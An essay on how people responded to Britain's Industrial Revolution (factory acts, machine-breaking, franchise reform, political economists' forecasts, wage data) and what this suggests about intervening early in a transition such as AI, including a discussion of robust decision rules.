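# What early responses to industrialisation teach about intervening before a transition

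## Industrial change in Britain and how to judge attempts to improve it

The Industrial Revolution was the move from hand production to powered machines and factories. It began in Britain around 1760 and had spread to continental Europe and the United States by about 1840. It changed where people lived, what work they did and who held wealth and power. Many people at the time saw it coming, or at least saw it under way, and tried to improve its outcome. Some campaigned for laws on factory work or for sewers, while others broke machines, founded cooperatives or planned revolution. Many early economists, then called political economists, advised leaving adult wages and hours alone. The results of this advice and effort are evidence about what someone who knew industrialisation was coming should have done.

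The question has come back because AI may be a change of the same kind. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes AI as a likely general purpose technology, like steam, electricity and computing. Such a technology raises productivity throughout the economy, not just in one trade. A *transition* is a change in technology large enough to reorder work, wealth and power across a society. An *early intervention* is a deliberate attempt to improve the outcome of a transition before its main effects have arrived or become fixed.

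### The machines and the towns

Spinning changed first. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in Lancashire in 1764 or 1765. It let one worker spin eight threads at once, and later far more. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769. It spun 96 threads and ran off a water wheel, so it needed a mill. Samuel Crompton combined the two designs in 1779.

Weaving took another half century to mechanise. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785 and opened a factory at Doncaster in 1787, but it closed after a few years. A Manchester firm, Grimshaw's, installed 24 of Cartwright's looms in 1790, and hand-loom weavers burnt down its factory. Other inventors kept working on the power loom, which became common only in the 1820s, after Richard Roberts patented a reliable cast-iron version in 1822.

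The threshing machine was the contested machine on farms, where beating grain from straw by hand gave labourers work through the winter. Andrew Meikle built a practical version in Scotland in the 1780s, and farmers in southern England adopted it during the wars with France, when labour was scarce.

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy summarises, found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830. Until then, the trades that used steam were too small a part of the economy, and getting the full benefit meant moving workers into factories. The first railway between two large cities, Liverpool and Manchester, also opened in 1830. History Home puts Manchester's population at a quarter of a million by 1831, when the city had no member of Parliament.

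### Who could make law

Before 1832 the House of Commons had 658 members from 389 constituencies, according to Spychal's *Mapping the State* (2024). A man's right to vote depended mostly on property or on some local privilege. *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, from the eighteenth-century elections project ECPPEC, gives historians' estimate of the electorate of England and Wales on the eve of reform as 366,000, while History Home gives 435,000. Both figures are about 3% of the population. Constituencies varied widely in size, and in the mid-eighteenth century the borough of Gatton had two voters and the county of Yorkshire 20,000. Most elections were uncontested, so men with a vote often had no chance to cast it. Only 74,638 people in England and Wales voted in 1831, according to University of Warwick figures.

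Defenders of the system appealed to "virtual representation", the theory that an MP spoke for the interests of the whole nation, so a town without a member still had a voice. The theory was a somewhat plausible description of how Parliament treated English property owners. *Mapping the State* notes that MPs with business or land in an unrepresented town did look after it, and that the share of members with commercial ties rose from one in nine before 1761 to one in four by 1832. A mill owner could get a hearing through such MPs, but it is much harder to see how virtual representation helped mill workers.

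The Reform Act of 1832 took the seats of 56 small boroughs and gave new ones to towns including Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield, according to The Victorian Web. For every three new borough voters, at least one existing voter lost the vote, according to History of Parliament's *Who could vote?* (2026), and the Act expressly limited the electorate to "male persons" for the first time. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, calculates that at most one man in six was on the register in 1847. In the towns, a man usually qualified by occupying a house worth £10 a year in rent, which shut out more men where rents were low. Under this rule, 25% of men qualified in the London borough of Lambeth, compared with 9% in Stoke, a pottery town. In Merthyr Tydfil, an ironmaking town, one man in sixteen had the vote. So the people most exposed to industrial change had little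 say in choosing the parliaments that legislated about it, both before 1832 and for decades after.

Parliament had few means of enforcing the laws it passed. Enforcement fell largely to unpaid local magistrates, mostly landowners and clergymen, who also oversaw relief for the poor. The government had no paid factory inspectors until 1833. Workers could not easily enforce terms for themselves either, because in 1799 and 1800 Parliament banned them from combining to press for higher pay or shorter hours. It repealed the ban in 1824 and restored part of it a year later. A typical weaver in 1812 had few legal options beyond petitioning Parliament, which matters when judging the weavers who broke looms. According to Kishtainy, a big difference today is that governments have tools for steering an economy that their predecessors lacked.

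### When people responded

The responses fall into five kinds. The last column counts the years from Arkwright's patent of 1769, a reasonable starting date for the factory.

| Year | Event | Kind of response | Years after 1769 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1779 | Crowds wreck spinning machines in Lancashire | Stopping machines | 10 |
| 1802 | Parliament passes the first factory act, for mill apprentices | Regulating work | 33 |
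| 1811 | Luddites begin breaking textile machinery | Stopping machines | 42 |
| 1817 | Robert Owen, a mill owner, proposes self-supporting villages with shared property | Common ownership | 48 |
| 1830 | Swing rioters break threshing machines | Stopping machines | 61 |
| 1833 | A new factory act creates paid inspectors | Regulating work | 64 |
| 1844 | Workers in Rochdale open a cooperative shop | Common ownership | 75 |
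| 1848 | Parliament passes the first Public Health Act | Public works | 79 |
| 1848 | Marx and Engels publish the *Communist Manifesto* | Revolution | 79 |

Only the machine-breakers responded quickly to industrialisation. Everyone else responded decades after the first mills opened, so an intervention in this history can be called "early" only relative to a particular effect. The inspectors of 1833 came about forty years too late for a child who had worked in a water-powered mill in the 1790s, but if Crafts is right about steam, they started work just as its main economic effects were beginning.

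### Judging an intervention

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose mills employ fewer children after a factory act. If mill owners were already replacing children with better machinery, some of that fall would have happened anyway, and the act caused only the rest. Similarly, if Parliament would have passed much the same law ten years later without a campaign, the campaigners gained ten years of protection, which is worth having but much less than all the protection since.

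Historians cannot observe how Britain would have developed without reforms such as the factory acts, so they compare towns that built waterworks early with similar towns that built them late, or trades covered by a law with trades outside it. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of a reform. For example, a town that could afford waterworks was probably richer to begin with, and might have become healthier without them.

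An average effect can also hide harm to particular groups, such as the voters who lost out in 1832. The verdict also depends on the date at which one judges. Kishtainy describes how cheap yarn from the jenny raised demand for weavers and increased their wages. After the power loom arrived, Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18-hour days for collapsing pay. Someone judging mechanisation by the weavers' fortunes would have approved of it in 1800 and been appalled by it in 1840. Living standards have risen enormously over two centuries, but the weavers of 1840 did not live to benefit from those gains.

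Attempts to improve industrial change should be judged by what a well-informed person of the time could have known, including how far the forecasts disagreed. It is unfair to blame people for missing what nobody could have foreseen, and just as wrong to treat a lucky guess as foresight. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 noted commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission; another expected three hours to be a long day's work. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) point out that some of the 74 turned out to be fairly good forecasters, but nobody in 1893 could have known which.

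### What "robustly beneficial" means

If nobody can tell which forecast is right, it makes sense to look for actions that would be worth taking under many of them. An option is *robustly beneficial* if one can expect it to help, or at least do no serious harm, across the range of plausible futures and reasonable moral views. The comparison is between taking the option and doing nothing, made separately in each future. An option fails if it would do serious harm in even one plausible future, however large its gains in the others. It must also help in some of them, because otherwise doing nothing would qualify.

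This differs from two better-known rules. Maximising *expected value* means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up, and choosing the option with the highest total. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, needs no probabilities. The regret of an option in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any available option would have produced there:

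Regret(option, future) = best available result in that future − result of the option in that future

One finds the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

The three standards can lead to three different choices. A hypothetical village that grows millet and cannot predict the rains could carry on as before, clear its drainage ditches, switch entirely to rice, or plant half of its land with each crop. The figures are invented harvests in tonnes, and the average treats the three kinds of year as equally likely.

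| Option | Dry year | Ordinary year | Wet year | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Clear the ditches | 59 | 103 | 35 | 66 | 65 |
| All rice | 0 | 120 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Half rice | 30 | 110 | 60 | 67 | 40 |

A villager who maximises expected value plants rice and has nothing to eat in a dry year. One who minimises the largest regret plants half of each crop, and in a dry year harvests half of what carrying on would have brought in. Only clearing the ditches is robustly beneficial, because it loses a tonne in a dry year and gains three or fifteen in the others. The success is modest, though, since in a wet year the village still harvests 65 tonnes less than it would have with rice.

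The case for rice also depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of a dry year rises from a third to a half, and the other two kinds of year are equally likely, rice goes from the best average of the four to the worst. The main worry about expected value in such cases, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) set out in *Tough enough?*, is that a policy that is best on one's favourite guess at the probabilities may be disastrous on another guess that is equally consistent with the evidence. The philosopher John Broome, whom they quote, would stick with expected value and estimate the probabilities as best he can. That is reasonable advice when the guesses are decent, but less comforting for someone in 1780 guessing what 1840 would be like.

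Under this definition, the judgement also depends on moral views. If a cleared ditch would cut through one family's only field, a villager who judges by total grain will still approve, but one who thinks it wrong to ruin a household for its neighbours' benefit will not, unless the neighbours compensate the family.

Lempert and colleagues use "robust" in a slightly different sense. They call a strategy robust if it has small regret across many futures and many ways of valuing the results, with regret measured against the best available alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad object that regret then depends on which other options are available. In the village, if there is no rice seed to be had, the largest regret from clearing the ditches falls from 65 tonnes to one, though nothing about the ditches has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad would prefer a fixed standard of what is good enough. Comparing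 with inaction also avoids the problem, but inaction may be terrible. If the village needs 30 tonnes to survive, carrying on means famine in a wet year, and an option could beat that and still leave people starving.

Being robustly beneficial is therefore a minimum requirement. It cannot rank the options that meet it, and it suits people with something to lose. Lempert and colleagues accept that people who believe their group has been badly wronged may care more about the few futures in which they could overturn the established order. A hand-loom weaver in 1840 might well have reasoned this way.

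The test also requires someone to list the plausible futures beforehand. For someone making that list in 1795, the evidence on the power loom was a factory in Doncaster that had closed and another in Manchester that weavers had burnt.

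## The view that nobody could usefully prepare for industrialisation

Someone listing plausible futures in 1795 could already observe many mills. Ben Garfinkel, formerly a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has asked what a person could have done earlier, and he doubts that there is a good answer. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to develop in a way that will foreseeably benefit people today. In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he considered someone in 1750 who wants to make the year 2000 better. Even if this person knew that industrialisation was coming and would be hugely important, Garfinkel couldn't see clearly what they should do.

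Garfinkel was examining a popular argument that working on AI is a good way to influence the future, because the long-term future matters most, technology will shape it, and AI will probably be among the most important technologies. He largely accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

### Importance and influence

A technology can change the world without giving anyone much chance to affect how it turns out. According to Garfinkel, a person has leverage only if there is an outcome that could go either way, that will last far into the future, and that they can recognise in advance as good or bad. The wheel and the steam engine were among the most important technologies ever invented, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early in the history of either to influence such an outcome.

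It is doubtful how much of the outcome was still open in 1750. Garfinkel suspects that even a large organisation would have found the institutions of the time very hard to change. The history of the vote supports this, since a reformer in 1750 who wanted only a member of Parliament for Manchester would have had to wait until 1832. The economy was also already on its course. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, works out the implications of Crafts's finding that Britain grew more slowly in these decades than historians had thought. Estimates of British output around 1850 have hardly changed, so slower growth before then means a higher starting point. On Crafts's figures, output in 1760 was about 60% larger than in the older estimates. Britain was well ahead of most of Europe before Hargreaves built the first spinning jenny.

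Garfinkel also thinks that lasting effects are rare. His examples of such effects are the design of the US Constitution, the outcome of the Second World War and the major religions. He thinks people could seldom have predicted which choice would turn out well.

People can also start too early. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks could not have influenced electrification. But Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that few people think about distant problems, so someone who does may be able to shape how others later see them. Lempel gave the example of a group of scientists who drew up ethical codes for genetic engineering in the 1970s, well before it had large effects. Some of the norms lasted and others are now outdated, and Lempel found it hard to say how much they had helped.

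Garfinkel still sees a case for working on AI. He doesn't think any way of improving the distant future is reliable, and work on AI could at least plausibly affect it.

### What someone in 1750 might have tried

When pressed for ideas, Garfinkel suggested a few, though he said he had not thought much about the scenario. One was to try to influence which country led. Industrialising first made Britain extremely dominant for a time, so someone with views about who would use that power best might have worked for or against it. Garfinkel doubts the effect would have lasted, because Britain's position had faded two centuries later. Its economic lead ended sooner. Wrigley recounts that around 1850 Britain produced as much as the rest of the world combined in a series of key industries, but by 1900 Germany and the United States had successfully challenged it. I don't think this settles the matter,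 because some effects of British power outlived it. In 2000 English was the main language of international business, and many people in Africa and Asia lived within borders that British officials had drawn. But nobody in 1750 could have known whether such effects would be good.

Helping machines to spread looks more practical, because individuals did it, but it may achieve little. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and built Arkwright's machinery there from memory, although British law forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. American merchants were already looking for someone with his knowledge, so he probably saved them only a few years. Where nobody wants a machine, bringing the plans achieves even less. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* (jasoncrawford, 2023) describes an imaginary time traveller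 who offers a steam engine to an ancient emperor. The emperor replies that it would occupy his best craftsmen for years, use iron he could put into weapons, and burn fuel his people need for smelting and heating.

Garfinkel also mentioned speeding up growth in general, which some people argue has good long-run effects. The case for it is strong if one cares about people in 1850. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* explains that some economic historians see industrialisation as the cure for workers' poverty and not its cause, so any delay prolonged the misery. The case is weaker for improving the world of 2000, because bringing the whole process forward by ten years might have made that world look like the world of 2010, which is richer but on much the same course.

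The forecaster Peter Wildeford raised a similar question in an online discussion. He asked what "aligning" the Industrial Revolution of 1760 to 1820 would have meant for someone living in 1720, borrowing AI researchers' term for making a system act as people intend. Participants mentioned some casual conversations about it at the Future of Humanity Institute but no serious work.

That still seems largely true of the question as Wildeford put it, though there is now plenty of writing on related questions. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, draw lessons from Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery as he watched it spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses the Industrial Revolution to argue for investment in skills and infrastructure. Both are about what to do now, not what a person could have done in 1720. Researchers have studied early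 action more thoroughly for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies of the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control. The plan failed, and researchers mostly treat it as a cautionary tale.

### What the leading economists expected

Garfinkel's imaginary Englishman knows that industrialisation is coming, but people at the time did not. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that an ordinary person in the 1790s knew of the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear of an industrial one at home. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading political economists of the age, all dismissed the possibility of sustained growth.

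Their reasoning was good. Production needs labour, capital and land, and the supply of land is fixed. Almost everything people made depended on what the land grew, including iron, because smelters had traditionally burned charcoal. More people needed more grain, more cloth needed more sheep, and more iron needed more woodland, all on the same land. As output rose, farmers had to plough poorer soil or work the good soil harder, so each addition of labour and capital raised output by less. Eventually growth would stop. Smith expected both wages and profits to be very low in a country where this had happened, and Ricardo attributed the limit to "the laws of nature".

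They also had a precedent. The Netherlands had been the richest country in Europe, about a century ahead of England. In 1700, 34% of its people lived in towns of 5,000 or more, but by 1800 the share had fallen below 30% and the economy had stagnated for a century. England in 1800 looked much like the Netherlands of the 1670s, with about 40% of its male workers in agriculture. Smith thought Britain was following the Dutch path, and a careful forecaster with the same evidence would probably have agreed.

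Coal broke the pattern because it supplied heat, and later motion, without taking up fields or woodland. The economists had seen coal burn all their lives, but *Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises* points out that scientists worked out the concept of energy only in the nineteenth century. Nobody in Smith's day could therefore see coal, wind and wheat as forms of energy. Economic statistics would not have helped much either, because output per head grew by only 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780, on Crafts's estimates. In 1798, Malthus published his warning that population tends to outrun food, just as it was ceasing to apply to his own country.

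The harm a wrong forecast does depends on the advice people draw from it. Malthus wanted Parliament to phase out poor relief because he thought feeding the poor would only increase their number. If growth was going to continue, this would deprive hungry people of food needlessly. Ricardo assumed the same limits to growth but wanted Parliament to let in foreign grain. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* describes foreign trade as the only effective escape from stagnation in this theory, and the landlords who supported the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, as the obstacle. Cheaper bread would help labourers whether growth was ending or only beginning, so Ricardo's advice could be sound even though his forecast was wrong.

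Once growth was obvious, forecasters could also overestimate it. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he then predicted progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The large effects nobody planned for

Coal also changed the climate. Mill owners switched from water to steam one at a time, for reasons historians still dispute. *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”* examines whether a shortage of water power was one of them, and lists irrevocable changes to the Earth's climate among the results of the switch. In 1896, 127 years after Arkwright's patent, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first calculated how far carbon dioxide might warm the planet. A conscientious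 person in 1780 might well have favoured coal because burning it spared the woods.

Industrial animal farming came later still. Farms now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and large indoor flocks became practical only after scientists discovered vitamins and antibiotics. Some people in 1800 cared about animals. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had asked in 1789 whether they could suffer, and Parliament debated a bill against bull-baiting in 1800 and passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. These reformers could act against the cruelty they saw, but they had no way to prepare for a system that depended on discoveries not yet made. Even a sensible guess, such as that steam engines would make horses redundant, could be wrong for a century. Railways and mines created more work for horses, and their number in Britain began its long decline only in the twentieth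 century.

Wrigley adds that the power to destroy grew along with the power to produce, and he doesn't say whether the benefits of industrialisation outweigh its dangers. So a person in 1750 who wanted to improve the year 2000 would have missed several of the largest effects and could easily have been wrong about the direction of others. Philosophers call this kind of problem cluelessness.

### Acting on visible harm

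Few of the people who tried to improve industrial Britain were planning for the year 2000. The reforms with the best claim to have helped came between 1802 and 1875 and addressed harms that were already visible. Parliament passed the 1802 act for apprentices already working in mills. Epidemics had been killing people in towns for decades before the Public Health Act of 1875 gave those towns duties over drainage and water. The reformers did not need a correct theory of economic growth to respond to these harms. Some looked a few decades ahead, as Robert Owen did in 1815 when he warned that the spread of factories would do lasting harm unless Parliament intervened, but that is much easier than looking ahead two centuries.

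If steam's main gains came only after 1830, as Kishtainy reports, Parliament had time to learn from the early mills before the factory system reached its full size. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI will also show concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, and that people will know more by then about how to respond. The British record supports waiting for such signs only where harm builds up slowly. Wildeford suspected that his own analogy might not hold here, because AI could transform the world much faster than steam did. Even in Britain, waiting harmed the families in the mills and slums.

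A sceptic could reply that these reforms were repairs rather than preparation, and that they made little difference to life in 2000. The second point is hard to deny, because by then every rich country had sewers and factory safety laws, including countries that industrialised long after Britain. If Parliament had acted twenty years later, Britons in 2000 would probably have had much the same protections, but people living during those twenty years would have gone without them.

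The campaign against slavery may be an exception. It bore on industry because Lancashire's mills came to depend on cotton that enslaved people had picked. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and the navy enforced the ban against other countries' ships. People in 1780 could judge without an economic forecast that ending slavery would be good for people in any later century. It is less certain that slavery would have survived until 2000 without the campaign.

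Garfinkel's scepticism is therefore strong for effects two centuries away and weak for effects within a few decades. Someone in 1750 would have been in the hardest position, with only a few early cotton mills to inspect, but could still have done something useful. In 1753 the House of Commons passed a bill for an annual count of the population, including births and deaths. The bill failed in the House of Lords, and Britain held no census until 1801. Without having to predict any machines, someone who got the bill through would have given later reformers half a century of figures on where towns were growing and how fast people in them were dying.

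## The case for leaving machines, wages and hours to the market

Many political economists thought workers would gain more from machines and free bargaining than from anything Parliament could do. They supported this view with predictions about wages, profits and trade, most of which economic historians have since checked.

Ricardo explains the argument well in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, although by the third edition of 1821 he no longer believed all of it. A machine lets a manufacturer make stockings with less labour. Competition then forces the price down, so everyone's wages buy more. Some workers do lose their jobs. If the same workers can make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, half the stocking makers are no longer needed. But the owner of the money that used to pay them still wants to earn a profit on it, so he will hire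 people to make something else. He will find buyers because, as Adam Smith had observed, people can eat only so much but never run out of other things to want.

Foreign competition was the other main reason not to interfere. If Parliament discouraged machines, their owners would take their capital to a country that did not. A machine in Lancashire would need at least some British workers to build and run it, whereas capital sent to France would employ none.

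Cotton spinning seemed to prove all this. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Many former spinners moved into weaving, where cheap yarn had raised wages. Economists who saw this came to expect every new machine to be just as painless. Some historians doubt that even the early machines were painless. Schneider argues in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that the Industrial Revolution did cause technological unemployment, disagreeing with economists such as Joel Mokyr who doubt that machines have ever caused it on a large scale.

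### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of his *Principles*, "On Machinery". He had assumed that whenever a country's net income rises, its gross income rises too. Net income consists of profits and rent, while gross income also includes what workers live on. Employers care about net income, but the number of workers a country can support depends on gross income.

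Ricardo imagines an employer with £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and pays the other £13,000 each year in wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves him £2,000 to live on. One year he has half the workers build a machine.

| | Before | While they build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
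| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year the employer has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as ever, but he can't pay wages with the machine. After taking his £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages, so he has to dismiss more than half of his workers. The rest, with the machine's help, produce £7,500, which covers their wages and his profit, so he has no reason to regret the change. According to the old argument, the money would be used to employ other workers, but in this case it has been spent on the machine.

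The example depends on the employer suddenly diverting money from wages to pay for the machine. Ricardo accepted that inventions usually spread gradually and that employers mostly buy machines with new savings. In that case the demand for labour keeps growing, but more slowly. He also thought that cheaper goods would let employers save more, and that these savings would soon create more jobs than the machine had destroyed. His follower John Ramsay McCulloch still argued in 1830 that machinery usually increases the demand for labour.

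Ricardo came to agree with workers that machines often hurt them, and said that this opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error". But he still advised Parliament not to discourage machines, because he thought capital would then go abroad.

Acemoglu and Johnson think that events changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. In 1817 he had rejected an argument from the economist John Barton that was similar to the one he later made himself. He then entered Parliament, sat on a committee on poor relief, and heard about the distress of the hand-loom weavers. Their explanation is plausible, though Ricardo's chapter on machinery doesn't mention the weavers.

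### Senior's last hour

The most famous prediction about working hours came from Nassau Senior, a professor of political economy at Oxford. He toured the Manchester mills in 1837, when campaigners wanted Parliament to limit the working day to ten hours. The law already limited workers under 18 to an average of eleven and a half hours a day. Hardly any mill could run without them, so this was in effect the limit for everyone.

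In *Letters on the Factory Act*, Senior imagined a mill whose owner had invested £80,000 in the building and machinery and £20,000 in raw material and wages. Its output sold for £115,000 a year, so each of the 23 half-hours in the working day brought in £5,000 over the year. The first 20 replaced the £100,000 of capital, the next covered the wear on the mill and machinery, and the last two produced the entire net profit of £10,000. Senior concluded that shortening the day by one hour would destroy the net profit, and that shortening it by an hour and a half would also leave nothing to cover the wear.

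Senior's mistake is in the £100,000. A mill doesn't use up its building every year, and he had already counted the wear separately. If the mill makes a profit of £10,000, the £100,000 must be the owner's yearly spending on cotton, coal and wages, which is the £20,000 spent five times over. A mill that runs for fewer hours spins less cotton, so its owner buys less. DeLong, in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls this failure to see that working capital falls with hours a "famous blunder".

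The next table corrects it for a day of ten and a half hours. Senior didn't divide the £100,000 between materials and wages, so the split of £60,000 and £40,000 is an assumption.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, Senior's method | 10½ hours, same daily wage | 10½ hours, wage cut with hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Cotton and coal | £60,000 | £60,000 | £54,800 | £54,800 |
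| Wages | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £36,500 |
| Wear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | £0 | £5,200 | £8,700 |

Profit falls by 13% if wages fall along with hours, and by about half if workers keep their old daily pay. A mill owner would have had good reason to object to either loss, though neither would have been ruinous.

Senior did allow for working capital when he considered a longer day. He added £2,600 to it for a thirteen-hour day, which is the right proportion, but he counted the sum once when the mill would have spent it five times. He thought profit would more than double, but on the corrected arithmetic it rises by about a fifth.

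His second argument doesn't depend on this mistake. About three-quarters of British cotton goods went abroad. If shorter hours raised prices, foreign customers would buy elsewhere, British mills would produce less, and each yard would cost more to make because the cost of the machinery would be spread over fewer yards. Prices would then rise again, until the cotton manufacture of England became "mere matter of history".

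Senior supported some government action. He accepted that children under 13 should work no more than eight hours a day, wanted the government to provide schools, and was so shocked by the workers' houses in Manchester that he called for a strict building law. But he objected to limiting adults' hours, and the factory inspector Leonard Horner agreed with him that a ten-hour day would be disastrous.

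### What happened when hours fell

Parliament passed a ten-hour law in 1847. Employers found ways around it until 1850, when a new act made ten and a half hours the normal day in textile mills. In *Factory Act Legislation*, an 1892 essay that won a prize endowed by a club of free traders, Jeans compared the predictions with the results. Cotton exports rose from about 1,000 million yards in 1850 to 3,500 million in 1872. The number of mills in Lancashire grew by 4% between 1839 and 1850, by 19% in the next six years and by 33% in the six after that. Wages rose too. In 1859 one inspector reported that no branch of textile work paid less than in 1833, and that the average increase was 12%.

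The evidence on profits is weaker because Jeans relied on factory inspectors, who had an interest in the law's success. One inspector wrote in 1881 that very few employers would willingly go back to the old system. Large mills seem to have done well, but small ones often could not afford the new machinery, and about three hundred tiny "cottage factories" closed between 1853 and 1863.

Output held up largely because owners ran their machines faster and gave each worker more of them to watch. Horner had believed in 1844 that the machines were already going as fast as they could. By 1859 he was reporting that many mill owners thought the law had done a great deal of good without harming their trade. This success came partly from making the workers work harder, and some of their delegates complained that they now did twelve hours' work in ten.

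Exports might still have grown faster with longer hours. Jeans credited the boom mostly to free trade, which opened foreign markets at about the same time. But the industry grew enormously instead of collapsing as Senior had predicted.

### Did wages rise?

The political economists' case depends more on wages than on Senior's arithmetic. If machines make goods cheaper and investment creates new work for people, *real wages* (wages adjusted for prices) should rise with output.

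For a long time, workers may not have shared in the gains from industrialisation. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. His figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), show that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, dated the stagnation from 1770 to 1840 and found that wages also became more unequal.

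The economic historian Gregory Clark is more optimistic. Acemoglu and Johnson compare the leading series for 1770 to 1833, in which real wages rise by 40% on Clark's figures and 21% on those of the historian Charles Feinstein. A recent estimate based on farm wages gives 13% with Clark's prices and 8% with Allen's. Much of the dispute is about how to measure the cost of living. But even on Clark's figures wages hardly rose until well into the 1810s, and nearly everyone agrees that they were rising steadily by the late 1830s. The dispute is therefore about whether workers waited one generation or two for wages to rise.

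Historians also disagree about who got the gains. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of the goods workers made, but the things workers bought, above all food, did not get cheaper in the same way. If Crafts is right, Ricardo's campaign for cheap imported grain was a better remedy than anything aimed at employers.

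In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, replied to people who cite this period as a warning about AI. Its paper, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, argues that the pause is at best contested. The paper's best point is that there was little growth to share. It puts labour productivity growth below 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, whereas Allen's figure of 46% over sixty years is about 0.6% a year. On the lower figure, much of the gap between output and wages disappears. Bad harvests, which employers did not cause, also made people poorer.

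The reply's other points are weaker. One is that the cost of Britain's war debt was to blame, but the interest went mostly to British lenders, and the government raised much of the money by taxing things that ordinary people bought. This helps explain why workers were poor, but it doesn't show that they got their share. Another is an objection to Engels's politics, which has no bearing on Allen's wage data. The reply also uses only averages, which can stay level while one large group is ruined.

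### The hand-loom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson describe such a group, the hand-loom weavers. In the good years between 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to a little over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Some witnesses were weavers asking for help, who may have exaggerated, but people with no sympathy for them reported the same decline.

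Few weavers could move to better work, which the standard argument says they should have done. The number of weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs. Factory owners preferred women and children, who cost less, and many weavers hated the idea of factory discipline. Factory workers did not share in the boom either, since their real wages fell by about 10% over the same years.

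The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, can't explain the whole collapse in weavers' pay. Average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815 while factory pay barely changed, so weavers' pay must already have dropped sharply. Yet Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. Weaving was easy to learn, the high pay of the 1790s had drawn in huge numbers of people, and war kept closing export markets. The power loom then made recovery impossible. The collapse is still evidence against the view that displaced workers would be fine if left to the market, because the spinners who had moved into weaving became trapped in it, as did their children.

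### Why Parliament refused a minimum wage

Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament to set a minimum rate of pay. In 1808 the minister George Rose proposed a bill to set one for cotton weavers, but withdrew it after other members attacked it. In 1811 a Commons committee rejected further petitions on the principle that the law should not interfere with people's freedom to sell their labour. Magistrates still had an old power to fix wages, and in 1812 weavers around Glasgow persuaded them to use it. When employers refused to pay the new rates, the weavers went on strike. The authorities jailed the leaders, and in 1813 Parliament abolished the magistrates' power to fix wages.

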